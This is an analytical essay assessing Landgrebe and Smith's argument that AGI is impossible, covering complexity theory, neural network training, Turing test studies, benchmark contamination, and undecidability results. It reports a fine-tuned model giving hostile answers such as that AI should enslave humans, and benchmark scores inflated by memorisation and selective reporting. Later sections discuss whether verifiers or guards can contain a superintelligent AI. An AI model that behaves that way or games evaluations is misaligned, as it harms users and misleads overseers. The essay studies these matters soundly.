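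In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith add that intelligent behaviour requires all of the brain's processes to work together, because drugs and mental illnesses that disturb only some of them do harm. This harm shows that a brain works less well when some of its processes go wrong, but not that every intelligent system needs a counterpart of each process. Even human brains can sometimes manage with much less than usual, since some children who have most of one hemisphere removed to treat epilepsy still learn to talk and go to school.

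### Making a mind without predicting one

A person can make a fair die without being able to predict a single throw, because they only need to know that an evenly weighted cube lands on each face equally often. The premise that emulation requires a predictive model (B1) is therefore doubtful if "predict" means forecasting what one particular system will do.

Simon's distinction between copying one hurricane and producing another storm of the same kind makes the same point. A machine of the same kind as a brain might still behave somewhat differently from a person, and Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, uses a musical analogy to explain why this need not matter. The SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler of the 1980s, could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing. People still made music with it, though the music sounded a little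 different. In the same way, a machine might have human-level intelligence without ever passing for human. A sceptic therefore has to explain why the missing part is essential to intelligence, although Simon acknowledges that the analogy does not show that anyone can build such a machine.

An individual artificial neural network is also hard to copy if you don't know its exact parameters. One slightly stronger connection in the copy can change a few critical decisions, after which the two networks behave very differently. But people can still make another network of the same kind.

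Rapaport reads the book as requiring a perfect model of the brain, and asks why an AGI would need perfection when humans manage without it. Landgrebe and Smith deny requiring this, and the definitions Simon quotes from the book support them. A model is *adequate* if it meets the requirements its makers have set. It is *synoptic* if engineers can use it to build or emulate all or part of the system.

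These definitions answer the charge of perfectionism but create another problem. Under them, B1 means only that engineers need a model good enough to build the machine. B2, the premise that complex systems have no such models, then means that no model good enough to build a human-level machine will ever exist, which is almost the conclusion itself. If "predict" instead means forecasting a particular brain in detail, chaos strongly supports B2, but B1 fails for the same reason as in the die example. The argument needs a single meaning of "predict" that makes both premises true, and the book does not establish one.

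### Why complex systems might have no models

Landgrebe and Smith summarise their case for B2 in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*. They argue that every predictive model relies on regularities in a system's behaviour, and that most systems do not behave regularly, so mathematics can predict only small portions of reality.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher who reviewed the book in 2022, illustrates the difficulty with self-driving cars. No amount of data from today's roads can fully prepare the cars, because their own behaviour may change how traffic works once there are many of them.

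According to Simon, the book supports B2 with a brief deduction and a long survey. The deduction starts from the fact that every computable model is a combination of certain basic functions. The book claims that any such combination is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex one. Simon replies that this confuses two meanings of "model". A program running on a computer is part of a logic system, but it can still represent something quite different, just as a map is a piece of paper but represents a mountain. He adds that the Game of Life runs on ordinary computers, yet seems so complex that one has to run it to see what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems. But they define an emulation as an imitation of behaviour, so mimicry may be all it requires.

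The survey is more persuasive. In it, Landgrebe and Smith go through the known types of model, including neural networks, and argue that each fails for systems with all seven features of complexity. Simon thinks it makes a strong case, and grants the premise for the sake of argument. He also points to NASA's DART mission, which hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away and changed its orbit. For Landgrebe and Smith, this is not a counterexample, because they say the solar system, viewed in terms of gravity, can be approximated well as a logic system. But if every natural system that someone models well counts as close to a logic system, no success can count against B2. Rapaport has the same worry about their definition of a complex system.

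Rapaport also argues that the survey may show that no *known* mathematical method can model a complex system, but the conclusion requires that no such method is *possible*. He finds phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics" at crucial points in the book, and doubts that the survey covers even all existing methods. For example, the book lists three types of computable logic, and Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at the university where he and Smith both work had studied for some 40 years.

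Turing's proof covers every program, including those nobody has written. Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in the book. The book says that modelling the mind would take a discovery greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

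Saba is more sympathetic to the book, calling it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI. He agrees that no known mathematics can model the mind, but objects to the word "never" because somebody may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require. He also doubts that builders need such a model, citing the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that people can build systems they do not understand.

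An older argument against machine intelligence does attempt a strict proof. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence the system cannot prove. They claimed that humans can always come to know that this sentence is true, and therefore that no such system can match the human mind. Simon identifies the weak step as the assumption that people can do this for every such system. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not depend on this older one.

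### A complex brain and complex thought

A brain regulates breathing and heartbeat and keeps its own cells alive, as well as thinking. Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but asks whether cognition has to be one too. He uses "cognition" to mean abilities such as reasoning, perceiving and using language. He points out that the book switches between "brain" and "neurocognitive system" and treats both as roughly the same thing as intelligence.

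Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A hot-air balloonist does not need to know the motion of each atom in the balloon, and most of that information would only be a distraction. Perhaps someone who wants to reproduce thinking can likewise ignore most of the brain's detail. The comparison works only if that detail averages out, as the motion of gas atoms does, and researchers do not yet know whether it does.

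The book's examples of systems that resist modelling include turbulence. Rapaport asks what this has to do with cognition, and Landgrebe and Smith answer that turbulence occurs in the blood vessels that supply the brain's neurons. Even if it does, they would have to show that a person's chess move or reply to a question depends on the exact pattern of blood flow, and not just on a steady supply.

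Simon doubts that a healthy brain has all seven features of complexity, since the evidence that it is chaotic is disputed. He also considers a weaker version of the argument, in which a machine must itself have the seven features to be intelligent. He sees no clear reason why software couldn't have them. For example, a neural network's parameters keep changing during training. Training can also get stuck among one set of solutions and never reach others, which makes it non-ergodic. The output of modern language models also depends on context.

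Landgrebe and Smith count all such programs as logic systems because a computer runs them. If running on a computer is enough to make something a logic system, no program can be complex, whatever it does. The claim that computers cannot run complex systems is then true by definition, and Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that intelligence requires complexity in this sense.

### How people cope with a complex world

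The book's argument starts from the brain. A separate argument, which Simon traces to Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper, starts from the world around it. In Simon's reconstruction it has three premises:

- No computer can adequately model certain complex systems, such as weather, markets and societies.
- People cope with these systems.
- If the brain were a computer, it could cope with them only by modelling them adequately.

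It follows that the brain is not a computer. If the third premise holds for machines as well, it also follows that no computer can cope with the world as people do.

Simon replies that this depends on what coping means. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather and the stock market, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If coping only means managing as well as people actually do, rules of thumb and rough models are often enough. Many of these are easy to compute, so a machine could cope in this sense without adequate models.

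Landgrebe and Smith accept that this form of the argument is flawed, but say that it is Simon's and not theirs. They still rely on a similar argument in 2026, when they write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people rarely respond without any preparation. A driver who meets a cow on the motorway for the first time brakes at once, but has years of driving and a lifetime of avoiding obstacles to draw on.

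Even the introduction to Landgrebe and Smith's article on reality and mathematics supports Simon's reply. It summarises their view that progress depends on flexible heuristics, which let people intervene in the world without describing it exhaustively. If heuristics are enough for people, an impossibility argument has to show that no machine can have heuristics about as good, and the lack of exhaustive models does not show this. A controller can hold even a chaotic system in place without forecasting it far ahead.

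Humans may still be much better than machines at finding the right heuristic in a new situation. Researchers can test for this difference in ability, but they could not prove it or rule it out with a theorem about models of the weather or the stock market.

### A network for every continuous function

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith replied to two theoretical objections. The first starts from the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved for neural networks in 1989. The theorem concerns networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output:

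g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

Training can adjust A, b and C, but the function σ, which each neuron applies to its input, is fixed. In the theorem's later, more general form, σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set of inputs and any margin of error ε, if there are enough neurons, some choice of A, b and C keeps g(x) within ε of f(x) for every input x in the set.

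Suppose f(x) = x², for x between 0 and 1, and each neuron outputs 0 up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Ten neurons can produce a line of ten straight segments that stays within 0.0025 of the curve. A hundred neurons reduce the largest error to 0.000025.

Simon considers the universal approximation theorem a remarkable achievement because it makes neural networks a very general tool. Some defenders of AGI argue that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that representing the function is not the obstacle, but they give three reasons why the theorem doesn't show that AGI is possible.

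One objection is that the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training on a finite amount of data may never find them. This objection is correct, and the size of the network is also a problem. If a function has 100 inputs and each is divided into ten segments, a simple grid has 10¹⁰⁰ cells. A function with enough structure can be approximated with far fewer neurons, but the theorem does not establish whether human behaviour has that structure.

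They next argue that the theorem covers only a bounded set of inputs, whereas complex systems are continually exposed to new conditions. The network for x², for example, continues in a straight line beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 it gives 2.9 instead of 4. But a person's eyes and ears have a limited range and a human life is finite, so the set of everything a person could experience may be bounded too. If so, the problem is that the set is too large for any training data to cover.

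Landgrebe and Smith's final objection is weaker. They doubt that there is a stable function to learn, because human behaviour is non-ergodic. People do answer the same question differently on different days, but a function can take everything that has happened to them as input and give a set of probabilities as output. Non-ergodic processes can also follow fixed rules, as the coin gamble does.

### Simulating a brain from physics

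The other objection starts from physics. The *Church–Turing thesis* of the 1930s holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, which holds that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

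Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum system, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of particles. A full description of 300 particles with two states each takes up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for any ordinary computer to store. A quantum computer can store such a state in about 300 quantum bits.

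Applied to the brain, the objection is that the brain is a finite physical system and that its state changes according to physical laws. For a closed quantum system, the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

turns the state at the start into the state at time t. H, the *Hamiltonian*, represents the system's energy and so determines how it changes, and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer could calculate the result as accurately as anyone likes, so nothing rules out a simulated brain in principle.

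Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They add that the simulation would need H and the starting state for both the brain's particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They say that nobody has such models or could measure the starting state.

This is a strong objection to simulating a particular brain atom by atom. It is less accurate about the Hamiltonian, H, since physicists know its general form for ordinary matter. It consists mainly of the particles' energy of motion and the energy of the electrical forces between them. Physicists lack the starting state and a computer that could handle it. An AGI also wouldn't need the exact state of anyone's brain. Any state of a working brain would do, though nobody knows how to specify one.

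Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory and would not predict the open world around it. But human brains do not predict the open world either. If an exact simulation received sights and sounds and could respond, it would cope with problems about as well as a person, so it would be an AGI by the book's definition.

### Models that "cannot be obtained"

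In their 2026 reply, Landgrebe and Smith change what "impossible" means in the argument. They claim that the models and measurements needed to compute the brain's dynamics "cannot be obtained", not that the dynamics are beyond computation. They call this "in-practice unobtainability", and say they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole.

The book's own definitions make it hard to call this a mathematical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a mathematical impossibility does not come from shortcomings in data, hardware, software or human brains. But missing measurements are a shortcoming in data, and a limit on the mathematics people can invent is a shortcoming in human brains.

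No program solves the halting problem, so nobody could write one even by luck. By contrast, if the brain's dynamics are computable, then some finite string of symbols is a program that behaves like a brain. People may never find that string, but writing it down is mathematically possible.

Undecidability results cannot fill this gap in the argument, because they apply to infinite families of problems. Perhaps no single method can find a good model of every complex system, but engineers who want to build an AGI need only one program that works.

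Children acquire general intelligence from a finite amount of experience in a changing world, so Landgrebe and Smith could not instead prove that no learner can do this. A proof about computers alone would have to identify something that children's brains can do and computers cannot, which is difficult for anyone who does not claim that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable.

It may also be physically impossible to measure every particle in a living brain accurately enough to forecast its behaviour for long. That would rule out a copy that keeps behaving like a particular person, but an AGI does not have to be such a copy.

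This leaves a technical impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith expect to be permanent, as they say some technical impossibilities may be. Their expectation has some support, because brains are extraordinarily complicated and researchers still cannot reproduce everything a worm does. But it is a forecast about human inventiveness, and they do not show that such a forecast can be certain. What engineers manage to build, with or without a model of the brain, is evidence for or against it.

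## Machines built by training instead of modelling

The engineers behind today's language models wrote a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the program's output. They did not start from a theory of language or a model of the brain.

### How training finds a working system

Suppose a sentence in the training data reads "The ferry leaves at noon", and the network has received all but the last word. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If it gives "noon" a probability of p, its loss for that word is −ln p, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent. Calculus then shows, for each parameter w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss L. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

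w ← w − η · dL/dw

Here η, the *learning rate*, sets the step size. A computer repeats this step over trillions of words. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the loss and the learning rate, but nobody writes rules about ferries, timetables or even grammar. In a later stage, reinforcement learning rewards the network for results that a program or a person can check, such as code that passes its tests.

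People built things without models long before computers. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and natural selection produced human brains without a model of anything. Saba relies on this difference between building and modelling when he cites McCarthy. His example is a LISP program that changes its own behaviour while it runs. He argues that the halting problem makes such programs impossible to model mathematically, yet ordinary computers run them. His claim about modelling is too strong, since particular programs may be easy to analyse. But Saba only needs to show that people can build a system without analysing it this way, and trained networks are better evidence for that than his LISP programs.

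In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith accepted that training produces models of a kind. They called language models "huge implicit models" and said that these cannot capture a complex system as a whole either. Accepting that training produces models makes the dispute more empirical, because researchers learn how much training can find mainly by testing what it produces. Whether anyone can write down an adequate model of the mind matters less if training can find one that nobody has to write or understand.

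### Networks that are hard to predict while they learn

Landgrebe and Smith class every program as a logic system because a computer runs it, but Simon sees several of their features of complexity in neural networks. Training can be chaotic, because a tiny difference determines which solution the parameters reach when they pass close to the border between two regions that lead to different solutions. A network's layers also do different jobs, so what passes between two elements depends on their types. Simon adds that even if software can't qualify as complex, neural organoids, which are programmable clumps of living nerve cells, surely do.

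To see how sensitive training can be, it is easiest to start with a case where it isn't, such as gradient descent on a single parameter w with the loss (w − 3)². Each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by |1 − 2η|, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth per step. With η = 1.1, it grows by a fifth, and w jumps from one side of 3 to the other. Training works for every learning rate between 0 and 1 and fails for every larger one, so the boundary between success and failure is a single point, η = 1.

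Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this boundary for a network with 16 inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and 272 parameters. Each of the network's two sets of connections had its own learning rate. For about 17 million pairs of learning rates, he trained the same network from the same start on the same data, usually for 500 steps. He coloured each pair's point on the map blue if training converged and red if the loss grew out of control. Then he doubled the magnification and repeated the procedure, about 50 times in all.

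The boundary kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale, which makes it a *fractal*. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks at similar boundaries in transformers, reports that the fractal dimensions he found were between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

Close to such a boundary, a change in the tenth decimal place of a learning rate can decide whether training works. Sohl-Dickstein found this pattern only at the boundary, in regions he had chosen by hand, and he expects other parts of the boundary to be smooth. If the first layer hardly learns, for example, the problem becomes almost as simple as the one-parameter case. But he notes that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so engineers can't stay far away from it. They use feedback instead, which doesn't require a map of the boundary.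 They watch the loss during training, and if it starts to climb, they return to a saved copy and lower the learning rate.

### Open conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machine-learning models "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue", though they expected such models to be useful in highly restricted contexts. Their 2022 book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, according to an anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). In the University at Buffalo's press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith compared GPT-3's convincing outputs to "clever parlor tricks", because users soon notice embarrassing errors among them.

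In the usual test of open conversation, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes per game. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and in 36 per cent without that persona. In a later version with 15 minutes per game, judges took GPT-5, also with a persona, for the human 59 per cent of the time.

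In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues removed the time limit, and 36 of their 37 judges identified the machine. They suggest that short limits explain machines' earlier successes, but they found no significant link between a game's length and whether the judge was right, and they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. As a benchmark, they had men imitate women, as in Turing's original game, and judges told the two apart in only 16 of 37 games.

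A newer model did much better without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had predicted that judges would spot ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish is rare in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Those who went by style did worse than chance, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. With so few games, the true rate of correct verdicts among judges who decided could be from about 35 to 70 per cent. The format was also easier for the machine than free conversation, because it only had to answer questions, five per game on average.

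These tests count heavily against the 2019 claim, at least for conversations of up to an hour or so between strangers. They don't show that machines can do everything people do with language, such as keeping a promise over several years or comforting an old friend. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people in six language and vision tasks and found that the gap was narrowing but hadn't closed.

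### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Many claims about AI progress rest on scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that these scores are poor evidence of general ability because the problems and their answers often leak into the training data (*contamination*).

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real faults in open-source software, using the software's own tests to check the fixes. Top models scored near 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after an audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The auditors also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

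Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. If the tests for all 82 problems (59.4 per cent of 138) rejected correct code, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 per cent on the benchmark's 500 problems. A score near 80 per cent would then be close to the most that skill alone could achieve, and nobody can tell from it how much comes from skill and how much from memory.

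SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older benchmark. They warn that some of the difference arises because the new tasks are longer and harder. They do not mention that in July 2026, three months before their paper, OpenAI said that scores on Pro had reached 80.3 per cent within eight months and that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

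The first of these figures shows that 23 per cent was not a lasting limit. The second makes the 80.3 hard to interpret. If every broken task always rejected correct work, no model could score above about 70 per cent by solving the tasks correctly. So either many of the broken tasks can be passed, or some models got the expected answers another way.

Other evidence also supports Landgrebe and Smith. They cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice test questions and commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test. They also cite work that found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. This can raise a score even if the model is no better. If 20 equally good variants are rated with random errors that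 have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the audits weaken the empirical case for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible. They also say that AI-generated code has high error rates and sometimes causes outages, but is very effective if people review it carefully.

They also predict that machines will fail if test developers keep renewing their tests with material held out of training, because the machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training data. Researchers can test this prediction. Read literally, it is already false, since almost any long sentence a user types is new and machines can cope with such sentences. It is more interesting if read as a claim that machines will fail at new *kinds* of problem.

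### Unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

There is no agreed test for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine can rival a crow. A crow flies, hides food and finds it again, and some crows make tools, all with one small brain. A program that writes proofs does none of this, so success in mathematics would not refute the claim. But crows are impressive partly because they work out unfamiliar situations for themselves, and researchers can test machines for that.

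ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Because the harness affects the score so much, only the 62.7 per cent result can be compared fairly with other models' scores.

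The foundation does not publish the games used for these scores, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them, although developers can train models on similar games. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The result is still awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, because anyone who had treated the March score as evidence of a permanent limit would have been wrong within six months.

An unsolved mathematical problem is an even better safeguard against contamination, provided it really is unsolved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had done a useful search, finding solutions in published papers that the list's editor did not know about.

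Other results were new. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them or confirm how many are new.

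Contamination cannot explain a correct proof that nobody had found before. But Landgrebe and Smith can answer as they did for AlphaGo, because mathematics and computer games are also confined settings with fixed rules. This reply is consistent with the book, but it means their case now depends on how well machines do in open settings, where good tests are scarce and the Turing test results so far count against their case.

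### Smooth losses and uneven abilities

Engineers can predict one thing about a trained network remarkably well, which is its average loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the results with a formula, a *scaling law*:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or pieces of words in the training data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces, the loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The constant 1.69 represents the part of text that no model of this kind can predict, much like the irreducible error in forecasts of children's grades. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that Hoffmann's constants did not fit the data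 well, but that the same formula with different constants did.

Scaling laws can hold over a wide range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But these laws are fitted to past results, and no theory predicts where they must stop holding. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues suggest in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024) that performance could level off or become unstable once a system exceeds some critical complexity. Their evidence comes from simulations of hypothetical AI progress under assumptions they chose, so it shows only that such a threshold is conceivable.

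Even when a model's loss falls smoothly, particular abilities may improve abruptly. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with the same probability and never notices a mistake. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, it finishes about one puzzle in 30,000. At 99.9 per cent it finishes 36 per cent of them, and at 99.99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Someone who counts only finished puzzles will see almost no success for a long time and then a sudden rise. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper that Landgrebe and Smith cite as evidence, reports that models failed at puzzles of this type once the puzzles became large enough. The calculation above weakens that evidence, because rare slips can make a model fail a long puzzle even if it knows the rule.

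Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that its loss on the training data does not show. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. When the model was then asked a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans.

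In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues studied how models fail when they have to reason for a long time. They gave models the same task again and again and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same in every attempt, such as a consistent wrong answer, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. The researchers call the share of error due to variance *incoherence*. They found that it rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, and also when a model happened to reason longer than usual about the same question. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally or less coherent. An engineer may therefore know quite well how often a model will fail at a hard task but have little idea how it will fail.

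Averaging several independent attempts reduces only the variance. If bias² is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, the error of one attempt is 0.4, and averaging four attempts cuts it to 0.175. This works for a numerical estimate, but it doesn't help a machine that has one chance to act, for instance when it deletes a company's files.

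## What can be proved about programs in general

Before a company gives a machine access to its files, it may want proof that the machine will never delete them all. But no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever issue the delete command, because such a checker would also solve the halting problem.

### A checker for one forbidden command

Suppose the checker exists, and someone wants to know whether a program P stops on an input x. They write a new program, W, with two lines:

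```
run P on x, and block every command it issues
delete all files
```

W reaches its second line only if P stops on x. Since the first line blocks P's own commands, W deletes the files exactly when P stops on x. The checker's result for W therefore shows whether P stops on x. This works for every P and x, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

For example, let P search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved or disproved this. A checker that could tell whether W is dangerous would settle the conjecture.

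Turning one problem into another like this is called a *reduction*. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice used one to prove a far more general result. *Rice's theorem* is about the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its function has that property.

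To prove it, suppose an algorithm could decide the property. Assume that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and pick a program Q that has it. To find out whether P stops on x, write a new program that takes any input y, runs P on x, throws away the result and then runs Q on y. If P stops on x, the new program computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never gives an output, so it lacks the property. Applying the algorithm to the new program would therefore decide whether P stops on x, which would again solve the halting problem.

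Rice's theorem applies to questions about what a program does, such as whether a tax program always calculates the right amount, but not to questions about its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

A *verifier* is a program that certifies other programs as safe. It is *sound* if every program it certifies is safe, and *complete* if it certifies every safe program. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. No verifier for the delete command can be both, even if it may run forever on unsafe programs. If one existed, you could run it alongside any program until either the verifier certified the program or the program issued the command. This would always determine whether a program issues the command, which no checker can do.

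A sound verifier must therefore sometimes answer "don't know" about a safe program. Suppose the only way to delete files in some programming language is the word DELETE. A verifier that certifies exactly the programs without this word is sound, but it can't certify the safe program "if 1 = 2, DELETE". A better verifier could work out that 1 never equals 2, but it would still need a proof or refutation of Goldbach's conjecture to reach a verdict on W.

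*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound verifier cannot certify. Let A be a sound verifier that always finishes and does no harm itself. In a simplified version of the construction, a program G runs A on G's own text. If A certifies G as safe, G deletes the files, and otherwise it stops. Certifying G would make A wrong. Since A is sound, it does not certify G, so G stops without deleting anything and is safe.

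Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this argument and see that G is safe, although A can't certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. Their conclusion depends on a strict definition of human-level reasoning, under which a system falls short if a person can provably solve even one problem that it cannot. The person's only advantage here is the extra premise that A is sound. A second verifier that started from the same premise could also certify G, though it couldn't certify the corresponding program built around itself.

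Like Turing's argument, this one works with a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program that a person can easily prove will not stop within T steps, while the AI system needs almost T steps to reach an answer. But Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

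In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reduction to a machine far more intelligent than people. Their function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on data D, which describe the state of the world, would harm humans. They do not define harm, and assume only that the machine's language has at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time. Their program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). Like W, it does harm only if T stops, so no algorithm can compute Harm in every case.

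Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a machine as stopping it when it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. This requires a verifier that is complete as well as sound. A cautious guard that blocks some harmless actions would not meet this definition, although most people would say it had contained the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice there will always be some small rate of error. But a guard with a sound verifier can limit its errors to blocking harmless actions.

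IMDEA Networks, one co-author's research institute, claimed more than the theorem proves. Its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, said the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible".

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published the main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to prove things about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

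Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. HaltHarm is a single program, and it is undecidable because it will run any Turing machine it is given. They assume a superintelligence could do the same. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This answer looks weaker now that many AI agents write and run code. But engineers can run that code with a time limit and without permission to delete anything, so nobody has to predict whether it will try to delete something.

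Alfonseca and colleagues also use *busy beavers* to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and writes the most symbols of any such machine with the same number of internal states. In 2021 they reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled every five-state case. Its proof, which the proof-checking program Coq verified, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

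A problem that is undecidable in general can thus be solved for every member of a large finite class. But this took considerable effort, even though these programs have only five states, and nobody had determined a new value of this kind for over 40 years. Even short programs can be very hard to analyse if nobody designed them to be understood.

### Complexity thresholds and prediction horizons

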